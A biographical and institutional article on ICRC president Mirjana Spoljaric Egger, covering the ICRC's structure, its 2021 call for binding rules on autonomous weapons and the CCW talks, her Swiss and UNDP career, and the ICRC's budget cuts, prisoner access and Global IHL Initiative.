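# Mirjana Spoljaric Egger: from Swiss diplomacy to the presidency of the Red Cross committee

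## The ICRC, the powers of its president and its 2021 position on autonomous weapons

The Swiss diplomat Mirjana Spoljaric Egger has been president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) since 1 October 2022 and is the first woman in the post. The ICRC, based in Geneva, protects and assists victims of armed conflict. Her office matters to the debate on autonomous weapons, which strike targets that no person has individually chosen, because many governments look to the ICRC for guidance on the laws of war and the president presents it to them.

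### The ICRC and its mandate

Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in 1863. According to its *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it is an association under the Swiss Civil Code, but with a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. It has that status because of the work states have given it, above all in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. These treaties are the core of international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to a conflict may fight and whom they may harm. They allow the ICRC to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians, and to offer its services to any side in a conflict.

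Under its statutes, the ICRC also runs the Central Tracing Agency, which searches for people separated from their families by war, and it receives complaints about breaches of humanitarian law. Another of its tasks, preparing "any development" of that law, covers its work on new weapons.

Neutrality means that the ICRC takes no side in a war and, in practice, that it works discreetly. When its delegates find abuses, they normally raise them in private with the army or armed group responsible, and the ICRC speaks out publicly only in rare cases. This approach gets delegates into prisons and across front lines, but outsiders often can't tell what the ICRC knows or how hard it has pressed. A public campaign for a weapons treaty fits this approach because the ICRC can call for a rule on weapons without accusing anyone, and the rule would apply to every side.

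The ICRC directs the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's international work in armed conflict. People often confuse it with the movement's other organizations, which are separate from it. The National Societies, such as the American Red Cross or the Turkish Red Crescent, work mainly in their own countries. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies links them and coordinates relief after natural disasters.

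### The Assembly and the president

The ICRC's supreme governing body is the Assembly, which has between 15 and 25 members, all Swiss citizens. The Assembly chooses its own new members, so no government appoints them. The ICRC put the membership at 17 when Joël Mesot of the university ETH Zurich joined in April 2026. The usual defence of the all-Swiss rule is that people from one neutral country won't bring the disputes of warring states into the Assembly. The rule also leaves a very large organisation answerable to a
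 few people. The ICRC's *The Office of the President* gives a staff of 17,000 in 90 countries and an annual budget of about 1.8 billion Swiss francs.

The Assembly defines strategy, approves the budget and adopts the ICRC's doctrine, meaning its settled positions. It normally meets six times a year. Between meetings, the Assembly Council monitors staffing, security and finances. The Council has five to seven members, including the president and vice-president. In an emergency it can act for the Assembly, which must then confirm the decision. The Directorate, made up of a director-general and three to seven directors, runs day-to-day operations.

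The Assembly elects the president by secret ballot for four years. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the approval of a majority of all members, and nobody may serve more than three terms. Under the internal regulations of the ICRC (2025), the president represents the organisation and is primarily responsible for its external relations. She chairs the Assembly and the Assembly Council, has the deciding vote in a tie, proposes the institutional strategy and nominates the director-general, and she may not hold another job.

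These powers are considerable within the ICRC, but they do not let a president set policy alone. The *Règlement intérieur du Comité international de la Croix-Rouge* (2025), the French original of the regulations, lists the adoption of doctrine and of general guidelines on developing humanitarian law among the powers that the Assembly cannot delegate. A president therefore cannot adopt a new position on a class of weapons without the Assembly.

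Spoljaric's commitments bind the ICRC, but she cannot make law or oblige any state to do anything, so outside the organisation she can only persuade. Her office does ensure that she gets a hearing. On 24 November 2026, for instance, Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. The influence of such advice is hard to measure. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted to Defense One (2021) that "many states are likely to take their cues from the ICRC" on autonomous weapons.

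### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In its May 2021 position paper, the ICRC (2021) defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensors and a generalised "target profile" determine what it hits, when and where.

When Peter Maurer, Spoljaric's predecessor, presented the paper, he used the example of a warship's defence against missiles. A crew member switches the system on. Its sensors scan the surroundings, and its software compares what they detect, such as an object's speed and direction, with the stored profile of an incoming missile. If the two match, the system fires. The crew decided to activate the system and can usually shut it off, but nobody picked out that missile at that moment.

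The test is whether a person chooses the specific target, not how sophisticated the machine is. The ICRC's later paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes even landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off. A missile that steers itself towards a target someone has already chosen does not count as an autonomous weapon.

A remotely piloted drone also falls outside the definition, at least while an operator watching a video feed selects the target and triggers the strike. Some armed "sentry guns" at borders and military bases already pick out human targets by themselves, but in 2021 the ICRC understood that a person still had to authorise each use of force. A software upgrade or a change of military doctrine might be enough to remove that step and bring the guns within the definition.

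An AI decision-support system might sift surveillance data and suggest targets to a commander, but a human decides whether to attack. The ICRC leaves these systems out of its proposed rules on autonomous weapons, but it does not regard them as harmless. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists over-reliance on the output as one of the dangers. A commander who approves every suggestion within seconds may have little more than formal control.

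### The position of May 2021

The ICRC first publicly voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. For years it did not specify whether these should take the form of a treaty, policy standards or shared good practice. In its position of 12 May 2021, it called for new, legally binding rules. Maurer presented the position to diplomats in an online briefing and set out three recommendations.

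The first recommendation is to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that a user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC reasoned that commanders who can't anticipate what will trigger a strike can't keep it within those limits, and that investigators would struggle to hold anyone responsible afterwards. It worried most about machine learning systems, because even their developers may be unable to trace how they reach an output, and especially about those that keep changing their targeting criteria while in use.

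The word "sufficiently" is hard to apply. The ICRC itself says that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, since the user never knows exactly what it will strike. The prohibition therefore needs a threshold, but the 2021 paper gives no way of measuring one. Scharre predicted that if states took up the recommendations, the debate would shift to what "unpredictable" means.

The ICRC gave an ethical and a legal reason for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. The ethical reason is that a decision to kill requires a moral agent who can deliberate, bear responsibility and hold back even where the law would allow force. A machine that matches sensor data to a profile does none of this, and the paper called the result "death by algorithm".

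The legal reason is more practical. Soldiers may not attack a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, or a civilian who is taking no direct part in the hostilities. Whether someone is protected in this way depends on conduct and intent, which no standard profile captures well, and it can change after a commander activates the weapon but before it fires. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killings.

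This prohibition depends on whether the target that triggers the weapon is a person or an object, so an autonomous strike on a vehicle could still kill people. Maurer named tanks, which have crews, among the targets that could remain permissible. The ICRC acknowledged that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers human beings, but judged them most acute where the target is a human being.

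The paper also argued that a ban would match existing practice, as the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a comment by the British campaign group Article 36 welcoming the position, pointed to a possible exception. A UN panel of experts on Libya had reported that in March 2020 drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunted down retreating forces. The "or" leaves it unclear whether any weapon chose its own target, so the passage is weak evidence against the ICRC's claim, though it suggests that the technology was already very close to being able to do so.

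**Restrict everything else.** The ICRC did not ask for a total ban. For the remaining systems it proposed a combination of limits, each of which addresses a way in which a lawful attack can turn into an unlawful one:

- *Targets.* States could confine the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A truck or a building may be a lawful target only while enemy forces are using it, and a sensor cannot easily tell.
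- *Duration, area and scale.* The longer a weapon stays active, the wider it roams and the more strikes it can make, the likelier it is that the facts the commander relied on have changed.
- *Situations.* States could bar use where civilians or civilian objects are present. Maurer asked his audience to imagine a sensor that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and a weapon that then strikes every bus over a wide area.
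- *Human supervision.* An operator should be able to follow what is happening, step in and switch the weapon off in time.

Most armed forces that used autonomous weapons in 2021 already observed limits of this kind. The systems were mostly active for short periods, well away from civilians and supervised by an operator, and many were fixed in place. The third recommendation would have required little change from those forces at the time. Its purpose was to keep such limits in place as weapons became more mobile and militaries grew interested in using them in towns.

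Supporters of autonomous weapons have serious arguments. These weapons react faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and let a small crew deploy them in large numbers. Some supporters add that machines will obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. The ICRC answered that humans are in charge in either case, so the proper comparison is between people who use weapons against targets they have chosen and people who use them against targets they have not chosen, and that the second group knows less about what it will hit. This is persuasive as a point about precision. But the paper's argument is based on how the weapons work and includes no field data, so it can't rule out that speed matters more than the lost knowledge in some settings, such as the defence of a ship at sea.

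Spoljaric inherited this position, and the ICRC has kept its substance. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a leaflet for governments, describes the same plan as a "two-tier" approach that prohibits unacceptable weapons and restricts the others. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still urging states to write the ban on targeting people into their draft. Maurer had acknowledged that it was "for States to decide" whether to adopt new rules and what to put in them.

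### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The states have mostly discussed the matter in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself contains mainly general provisions. The prohibitions are in protocols annexed to it, as *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains. There are five protocols so far, and the parties can add more. Protocol IV, the ICRC's favourite precedent, banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely.

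Parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of governmental experts in 2016. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, but not a treaty. They hold a review conference every five years, which is the natural time to start work on a new protocol. The seventh took place in November 2026. Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had jointly appealed in 2023 for new rules by 2026, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that they renewed the appeal in August 2026.

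The CCW has 128 parties and takes its decisions by consensus, so in practice any one of them can stop a proposal. Obstruction can start well before the parties discuss substance. A 2025 conference on the CCW's protocol on mines and booby-traps reached no consensus even on the agenda or the rules of procedure, according to the official report in UNODA's library.

The need for consensus also affects the wording of agreements that pass. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states at the 2026 review conference favoured a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant to bind themselves. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left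 its legal status open.

The argument for putting up with this procedure is that it includes the countries building the weapons, and a treaty without them would mainly restrain countries that have none. The landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions ban of 2008 count against it. Willing governments negotiated both outside the CCW after talks inside it had fallen short, though several major military powers have never joined either treaty. In 2021 Article 36 was already telling states to start negotiations at the next review conference or begin the process independently, but five years later the ICRC was still asking for a new CCW protocol.

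## Education, the Swiss foreign service and the United Nations, to 2022

Spoljaric came to the ICRC after about two decades in Swiss diplomacy and at the United Nations. Most of her posts dealt with the management, finances and politics of international organisations. One large programme near the end of this period involved ordinary firearms and ammunition. She also spoke about artificial intelligence at least once.

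### Education and first posts

Spoljaric was born in 1971 in Ludbreg, a Croatian town then in Yugoslavia. She studied philosophy, economics and international law at university in Basel and Geneva, earned a master's degree, and worked as a research assistant in Basel's law faculty. According to her official ICRC biography, *Mirjana Spoljaric Egger*, she speaks Croatian, German, French and English.

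She joined the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) in 2000. Switzerland joined the UN in 2002, after a referendum, so her career covers almost all of the country's time as a member.

Early in her career, she worked at the embassy in Cairo and at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs in Bern, where she was desk officer for international finance institutions such as the World Bank. The official biographies do not give dates for either job. From 2004 to 2006 she also taught part-time at the University of Lucerne on global governance, or how states handle shared problems without a world government.

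From 2010 to 2012 she was on secondment to UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees. She worked from Amman as senior adviser in the commissioner-general's office. UNRWA runs schools and clinics in Jordan, Lebanon, Syria, the West Bank and Gaza, and gets nearly all its money from voluntary government contributions. *Mirjana Spoljaric Egger assumes the presidency*, an ICRC news release of October 2022, lists her areas of work there as organisational development, management reforms and external relations. These overlap at UNRWA because donors want to see reform before they pay.

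She also served as counsellor and head of the political team at the Swiss mission to the UN in New York. Switzerland had no seat on the Security Council until 2023, so its diplomats could follow the Council's work and speak in open debates but not vote.

### The UN division in Bern

Her most senior Swiss post was head of the FDFA's division for the UN and other international organisations. When the FDFA (2021) welcomed her election to the ICRC, it said she had been the division's deputy head before becoming head in 2015. Some biographies date her appointment as head to 2012, the year she left UNRWA, but that may be when she joined the division.

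The division works out what Switzerland wants from the main UN bodies and conferences, so that Swiss diplomats take the same position in each. The United Nations' *Ms. Mirjana Spoljaric Egger of Switzerland* (2018), which announced her next job, calls her "instrumental" in shaping coherent Swiss policies. Her UNDP and ICRC biographies repeat this praise almost word for word, so it probably comes from a single CV. It gives little detail about what she achieved.

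Spoljaric represented Switzerland in negotiations on UN reform and the UN budget. On 31 May 2018, while she headed the division, the General Assembly adopted a resolution reorganising the UN's development work. Jürg Lauber, then Swiss ambassador in New York and now the ICRC's vice-president, gave the Swiss position. In *Repositioning of the United Nations development system*, Lauber (2018) called the resolution crucially important to everyone in the room.

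The reform changed who coordinates the UN agencies in each country. Until then, the local head of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had usually held that job too, so UNDP was supposed to coordinate its own rivals impartially. The resolution separated the two roles and had the coordinators report to the Secretary-General. Spoljaric moved to UNDP a few months later, so she dealt with the consequences at the agency that had lost the role. The public record does not show how much she contributed to the Swiss position and how much the mission in New York did.

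Switzerland also ran a long campaign at the UN for a seat on the Security Council. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, dates the candidacy from 2011. The General Assembly elected Switzerland on 9 June 2022 with 187 votes, according to the FDFA's *Switzerland has always had an interest in stability, peace and security* (2022). Spoljaric Egger had left the Swiss service by then.

Working from Bern, Spoljaric was also responsible for "International Geneva", the cluster of international bodies in the city, and for Swiss policy as their host. A host government has to settle matters such as the organisations' legal status and their staff's immunities. In October 2017 the FDFA counted some 250 missions and delegations in Geneva, representing more than 170 states, and an international community of about 43,000 people, including families. The city hosted more than 2,500 international meetings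 a year.

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons were among the meetings held there in those years. Her official biographies do not connect her with them.

### The regional bureau at UNDP

On 17 August 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Spoljaric director of UNDP's regional bureau for Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association of former Soviet republics. She started on 15 October, with the rank of assistant secretary-general. According to UNDP (2018), the bureau covered 17 countries and one territory, in an area that included the Western Balkans, the South Caucasus and Central Asia. The Swiss government saw the appointment as a gain in influence, and the FDFA's *Ambassador Mirjana Spoljaric Egger appointed UN Assistant Secretary-General* (2018) describes the position as "politically and strategically important".

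Spoljaric had about 2,600 staff, most of them in the region, according to *Switzerland’s top UN diplomat in New York*, a Swissinfo profile based on an interview with her. The profile wrongly calls her the head of UNDP. She ran one of its regional bureaus, and Achim Steiner ran the programme. UNDP advises governments rather than building wells or operating hospitals, and Spoljaric said it offered knowledge gathered in 170 countries about what works and what doesn't.

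She told Swissinfo that being Swiss had played no role in her selection, but that Swiss diplomacy had taught her how much impartiality and objectivity matter in dealing with governments. "This neutrality is very useful to me now and it is appreciated," she said. She added that her bureau could achieve nothing without good relations with the European Union, Russia and Turkey.

That balance became much harder to keep in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, one of the countries UNDP was advising. The interview predates the invasion, so it shows how she understood impartiality but not how well it held up.

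Her views on development finance followed from the region she was responsible for, where most countries were middle-income. She argued that a discussion of poverty should not stop at the poorest states, since bad government, corruption or conflict can quickly ruin a prosperous one, citing Syria and Zimbabwe as examples. The UN's development goals for 2030, she said, were mainly about helping countries raise the money themselves. She wanted working tax systems, a larger share of raw-material revenue for the producing countries, better governance to attract investment and an end to illicit financial flows. This approach suits countries with an economy to tax better than very poor states or states at war.

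She made a similar case in an opinion piece during the COP24 climate conference of December 2018. According to Devex's *Mirjana Spoljaric Egger*, she presented clean energy as a chance for the region to create jobs, invest in manufacturing and modernise its energy supply.

She wrote most often about women's equality. She thought the 2030 goals were unlikely to succeed without it, and said that resistance to it was not confined to any one culture or religion. UNDP's *A digital generation where every girl counts* (2021), an article under her name, discusses equality in technology. More than 60 million women in Europe and Central Asia had no access to mobile internet in 2020. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, one girl in three reported that her family had discouraged her from studying science or technology. Spoljaric called equality "a goal unto itself" and added an estimate that closing the gender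 gap in these fields could create 1.2 million more jobs in the EU.

### Small arms in the Western Balkans

The wars of the 1990s left large numbers of guns in the former Yugoslavia, and the collapse of public order in 1997 did the same in Albania. In July 2018, three months before Spoljaric started at UNDP, the governments of the Western Balkans adopted a "roadmap" for bringing small arms under control by 2024. Its seven goals included bringing gun laws into line with EU rules, cutting trafficking and destroying surplus stocks. The roadmap was a political commitment rather than a treaty, with regular progress reports and foreign funding.

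UNDP helped to run it through SEESAC, its small-arms centre for the region. Spoljaric spoke for UNDP at a review meeting in Berlin on 31 January 2020. According to UNDP's *Berlin conference to review Western Balkans’ effort to eliminate illegal firearms* (2020), she told the ministers that more human rights abuses were committed with small arms than by any other means, and called these weapons "a tool for terror". She also described illegal firearms as an obstacle to development.

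The programme had two main sources of money. Germany paid for a project of about $6.3 million, which UNDP's regional hub in Istanbul coordinated through SEESAC. The German project financed eight smaller ones from 2019, including a ballistics laboratory in Serbia, a weapons storage facility in Montenegro and work against gun smuggling in Kosovo. The second source was a trust fund that UNDP and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime set up in March 2019, which had raised $21.8 million by the end of 2021.

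UNDP reported that in 2019 the authorities destroyed 21,000 small arms and more than six million pieces of ammunition. In the first half of that year they also seized 1,886 firearms. UNDP attributed the seizures to the roadmap, but police confiscate guns anyway, and without a figure for earlier years it is hard to tell how many more they seized because of the roadmap.

The pandemic then slowed the work. The Western Balkans SALW Control Roadmap MPTF's *2020 Annual Report* (on a multi-partner trust fund for controlling small arms and light weapons) shows that the agencies spent only $0.8 million in 2020, about a ninth of what they had received. Work picked up in 2021. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, the fund helped the army dispose of 1,000 rocket-propelled grenades and paid for a campaign against celebratory gunfire that reached some 300,000 people.

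Gun violence hardly changed. UNDP estimated that firearms killed, injured or threatened 993 people in the region in 2019. The trust fund's figures add up to 950 for 2020 and, in the Western Balkans SALW Control Roadmap MPTF's *2021 Annual Report* (2022), to 973 for 2021. The fund's totals exclude suicides, which both reports list separately. Recorded firearm incidents rose from about 2,700 in 2020 to about 3,100 in 2021, but most of the rise came from seizures, which count as incidents. Three years, two of them during a pandemic, are too few to judge a programme of this kind, but the results up to 2021 are clearer for weapons destroyed and police trained than for people protected.

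UNDP hired the consultancy First Call Partners to assess the German-funded project. Smith, Greyling and colleagues (2023) gave a positive assessment overall in *Final Evaluation of the UNDP Regional Project*. They found that all eight projects had delivered what they promised, although most ran late, and that the early German money had helped the roadmap gain momentum. They also found that UNDP's monitoring was better at recording whether projects had been carried out than what difference they had made.

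Two of their criticisms concern things Spoljaric had stressed in public. Smith and colleagues found a clear commitment to gender equality on paper but "limited observable changes". Human rights, on which she had based her case in Berlin, were not a strong part of the projects. She was several levels above the people who designed the projects, so both the criticism and the credit belong more to her bureau than to her. The roadmap outlasted her time at UNDP. In October 2024 the region's interior ministers endorsed a new version for 2025 to 2030, according to SEESAC's *The Western Balkans SALW Control Roadmap*.

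### Artificial intelligence before the ICRC

On 15 May 2019 Spoljaric spoke at a forum in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, on new ways to fight corruption. UNDP's *Regional Director’s remarks at the Forum on Innovations in Anti-corruption* (2019) lists artificial intelligence and blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, among the tools that could help. She reasoned that governments produce more data as they move their procedures online, and that software can search these data for warning signs of corruption. She also mentioned a simpler remedy that UNDP had supported in Albania, Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which was to offer many public services in a single office so that officials have fewer chances to ask for a bribe.

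She then warned that the same technologies carry risks and create "new dimensions of vulnerability". She proposed establishing "the right normative frameworks", giving everyone access and protecting individuals from misuse. This passage is weak evidence that she already held the views behind her later campaign, because UN officials said much the same about new technology in many speeches of the time, and she did not say what the rules should contain or whether they should be binding. Her subject was public administration, and the speech does not mention weapons. Her 2021 article on girls and technology mentions neither weapons nor AI.

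## Election and record as ICRC president, 2021 to 2026

Spoljaric was running a UNDP regional bureau when the ICRC's Assembly elected her president on 25 November 2021. By the time she took over from Peter Maurer on 1 October 2022, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Six months later, the ICRC approved the largest cuts in its history.

### The first woman, and another Swiss diplomat

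The ICRC announced a renewable four-year term for Spoljaric Egger. Maurer had decided to leave after ten years and stayed until September 2022, so she had ten months to prepare.

In her first statement as president, published at the handover, Spoljaric spoke of new and long-running wars and of climate change, which she said was hurting the most vulnerable. She promised to raise the needs of people in war zones with "those with the power to act", to keep helping them after the world had lost interest, and to promote humanitarian law. She said her priority for the first months would be listening to them and to the ICRC's staff. She did not mention money or weapons technology, which both soon took up much of her time.

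She was the first woman to hold the post since the ICRC's founding in 1863, according to Swissinfo's *Red Cross elects first female president*. The first woman on its governing body, the Geneva lawyer and historian Marguerite Frick-Cramer, had joined more than a century earlier, in November 1918, after helping to build the agency that traced prisoners in the First World War. No international organisation had put a woman on its governing body before, and Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971.

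Spoljaric is the fourth president in a row with a background in Swiss diplomacy, after Cornelio Sommaruga, Jakob Kellenberger and Maurer. The case against the Assembly repeatedly choosing Swiss diplomats is that the ICRC has to be independent of every government, including the Swiss one, which is its host and one of its main donors. A president who has spent years in the Swiss foreign service may find it hard to convince a suspicious government of that independence. Choosing diplomats also means passing over people who have spent their careers in the field, running relief operations or visiting prisons.

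The main argument for choosing a diplomat is that the president spends much of her time asking governments for things they are reluctant to give. The rules require a Swiss citizen, and few Swiss citizens outside the diplomatic service have much practice at this. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality is a weaker argument than it used to be, because Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022 and Moscow has since said that it no longer considers the country neutral.

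### The financial crisis

In its appeal to donors, the ICRC set a 2023 budget of 2.8 billion Swiss francs, with 19% more for field operations and 11% more for headquarters than the year before. It expected to return to its high level of activity from before the pandemic. But on 30 March 2023, its governing board approved a plan to cut 430 million francs.

The ICRC (2023) gave several reasons. It starts spending before an appeal is fully funded, so it has little time to adjust if money expected late in the year does not arrive. At the end of 2022, several donors pledged less than it had expected, while inflation helped push up its costs. It began 2023 with a deficit of about 140 million francs. Donor governments were also planning smaller aid budgets. They tied more of their money to particular crises, which left the ICRC short of funds in wars that had attracted less attention.

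These reasons are plausible, and other aid organisations faced the same pressures, but they don't explain why the ICRC had planned for so much money. It defended the appeal as only 0.3% above what it had carried out in 2022. It had expanded that year because of the war in Ukraine, so it was treating an exceptional year as normal just as donors were preparing to give less. Most of the growth happened before Spoljaric arrived, but by the time the shortfall appeared she was chairing the Assembly, which approves the budget.

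| Budget | Swiss francs | Job cuts announced |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, as planned | 2.8 billion | none |
| 2023, revised | 2.4 billion | about 1,800 people |
| 2024 | 2.1 billion | about 270 posts at headquarters, more elsewhere |
| 2026 | 1.8 billion | about 2,900 full-time positions |

The job figures cannot be added together because some count people and others count full-time positions. The 1,800 were redundancies, while Swissinfo put all job cuts for 2023 at about 3,000.

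In the first round of cuts, the ICRC decided to close 26 of its 350 locations, including its delegations in Mauritania, Malaysia and Greece. It scaled back large offices such as Nairobi, Amman and Bangkok and gave out less cash aid. Even then it was 400 million francs short, according to Swissinfo, and Spoljaric asked the big donor countries for help at a rare press conference in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council announced in *Switzerland contributing to ICRC’s financial stability* that it would ask parliament for a one-off 50 million francs, about an eighth of the shortfall. Robert Mardini, the director-general, called the next round of cuts "unavoidable and painful". He left the ICRC at the end of his first term.

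Under Spoljaric the ICRC has used the cuts to concentrate on front lines and places other agencies can't reach, and on tasks the Geneva Conventions give it, such as protecting detainees and promoting humanitarian law. When the Assembly approved the 2026 budget in November 2025, the ICRC said it would give priority to Sudan, Israel and the occupied territories, Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It would also look for money beyond its traditional donors. Voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies accounted for about a third of the 2,900 positions cut. Bluewin's *ICRC has to give up 2900 full-time positions worldwide* (2025) reported that about 200 people at the Geneva headquarters would be affected.

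The ICRC said these cuts were designed to preserve operations in the field, but over the whole period the field budget has fallen by a slightly larger percentage than the headquarters budget. The ICRC (2025) budgeted 1.6 billion francs for operations in 2026 and 199.9 million for headquarters, about 36% and 32% less than in the original plan for 2023. Some of the difference may be unavoidable, since an organisation needs a payroll department and legal advisers whatever its size. But anyone who has lost a job in a field office could fairly ask why Geneva's share of the budget has not fallen.

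The ICRC's budget is now about a third smaller than the one it planned for 2023, before accounting for inflation. Its staff has fallen by about a quarter, from 22,700 in early 2023 to the 17,000 it now reports. The ICRC's *Renewed Appeal 2026* (2026) described chronic underfunding as a growing threat to its work.

When the ICRC announced its 2026 budget, Spoljaric said aid money could never keep pace with wars as fierce, long and widespread as today's. She wants governments to prevent wars and to obey the law when they fight, so that fewer people need aid.

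### Prisoners, hostages and neutrality

The Geneva Conventions give the ICRC its clearest rights in detention. As Spoljaric (2026) told the UN Security Council in May, prisoners of war and detained civilians have a right to ICRC visits in any international armed conflict, including occupation. Delegates check how detainees are treated and carry messages to their families. They also help track who is being held, which makes it harder for a detainee to disappear.

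But the ICRC cannot enforce this right. If a government refuses, delegates can ask again, or ask other governments to apply pressure. Spoljaric told the Council that states deny or severely restrict access "in far too many instances". She did not name them in that passage, in keeping with the ICRC's usual practice.

Two weeks after Spoljaric took office, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, accused the ICRC of doing too little for Ukrainian prisoners. He was especially angry about Olenivka, a Russian-run prison camp where an explosion had killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners in July 2022. The ICRC replied that it had been asking for access and could not force its way into a prison.

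The ICRC's access to prisoners of war in Russia and Ukraine has stayed very uneven. The organisation told AFP that it had visited more than 9,800 prisoners on both sides by August 2026, but "mainly in Ukraine". Its last visit in Russia was in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026). Both countries probably still hold thousands of prisoners.

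Spoljaric visited Moscow on 1 and 2 July 2026. Access to prisoners of war was one of the main subjects, according to the ICRC news release *Russia* (2026). La Télé's *Mirjana Spoljaric, présidente du CICR, en visite à Moscou* (2026) reported that she also wanted to discuss missing people and the protection of civilians and infrastructure, at a time when Russia was regularly striking Ukrainian energy sites. She was due to see the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, on the first day and the human rights ombudsman, Yana Lantratova, on the second.

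She also held a working meeting with Maria Lvova-Belova, Russia's children's rights commissioner (Kremlin, *Maria Lvova-Belova’s meeting with ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, 2026). The International Criminal Court has wanted Lvova-Belova since March 2023 over the alleged unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children, which Russia denies. A critic of the ICRC could say the meeting lends respectability to a suspect. Under the ICRC's working method, however, delegates have to talk to Russian officials to get any information those officials hold about missing children.

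The public results were modest. RIA Novosti's *Аппарат Лантратовой и МККК договорились продолжить обмен информацией* (2026) reported that the ombudsman's office and the ICRC had agreed to continue exchanging information. Before the visit, Spitsyna wrote in the Russian government's newspaper (*Яна Лантратова и президент МККК планируют встретиться 2 июля*, 2026) that the ICRC takes part in checks on prisoners who served in the "special military operation". Russian officials normally use that phrase for their own soldiers, so these prisoners are probably Russians held in Ukraine. When the ICRC answered AFP in late September, almost three months after the trip, its last visit in Russia was still the one in 2024.

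Discretion has brought the ICRC little access, and it is unclear whether the approach still makes sense. An open quarrel with Moscow could put some of the ICRC's work at risk. It has observed prisoner exchanges since 2025 and has had hundreds of thousands of contacts with relatives of the missing. But discretion also leaves families unable to tell whether silence means progress. The ICRC gave the date of its last visit in Russia only when it confirmed a BBC report.

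The ICRC has long argued over whether to protest publicly. In October 1942, when its leaders already had reports of the mass murder of Jews, most members of the committee favoured a public protest, but the leadership stopped it. Frick-Cramer, one of those in favour, doubted that an appeal would have any immediate effect on Germany. But she thought it would not harm the ICRC's work for prisoners, which the warring states needed for their own soldiers, and she warned that silence could endanger the ICRC's existence. Her reasoning is harder to apply to Russia today, where visits to prisoners have already stopped, but for the same reason a protest may also put less at risk.

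The ICRC has faced complaints from both sides over its work in Israel and Gaza. Hamas and other armed groups took about 250 hostages from Israel on 7 October 2023, and ICRC delegates were never able to visit them in captivity. Israeli ministers and hostages' families accused the ICRC of not trying hard enough, and some derided it as a taxi service because its vehicles appeared only when hostages were being released. The ICRC replied that it had asked for access from the beginning but could not search for hostages in a war zone without their captors' agreement. Its delegates collected hostages once Israel and Hamas had agreed on a release.

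Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the attack. Palestinians and human rights groups wanted the ICRC to object more loudly. The ICRC gave them much the same answer, that it was pressing for access and the decision lay with Israel. The law differs between the two cases. Taking hostages is itself illegal, so the remedy is to free them, whereas an occupying power may detain some people but must let the ICRC see them.

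The ICRC's answer about its powers is accurate, but it presses its case in private, so outsiders can hardly prove or dismiss the accusation of timidity.

### The Global Initiative

Spoljaric told Gsteiger (2026), in *Humanitarian crisis deepening amid global conflicts, says ICRC president*, that civilians in Gaza and Ukraine are unprotected above all because political will is lacking. Her main attempt to build that will began in September 2024. After visits that month to Lebanon, Syria, Israel, Gaza and the West Bank, she told the UN General Assembly that respect for humanitarian law was "in crisis". She invited every state to join a Global Initiative that the ICRC was launching with Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa. In *United Nations*, its release on her speech, the ICRC promised two years of work on concrete recommendations and a global meeting in 2026.

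The initiative does not try to write new Geneva Conventions. Nearly every government already accepts the existing ones, and Spoljaric's complaint is that too few make them a priority when they plan operations or support an ally. Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war* describes work on four broad subjects:

- preventing violations, partly by sharing what has worked in other armed forces
- protecting hospitals and other civilian infrastructure
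- applying the law to new technology and to war at sea
- using respect for the law to help peace talks

Because the founders come from five regions and include two permanent members of the Security Council, China and France, governments could not easily dismiss the initiative as a Western project. Membership reached 111 states by May 2026 and 118 by mid-August. Spoljaric kept campaigning, and on 1 September she met President Cyril Ramaphosa in Pretoria, according to ICRC's *South Africa* (2026). Later that month, in ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026), she and the founding states urged governments to send their most senior people to the global meeting.

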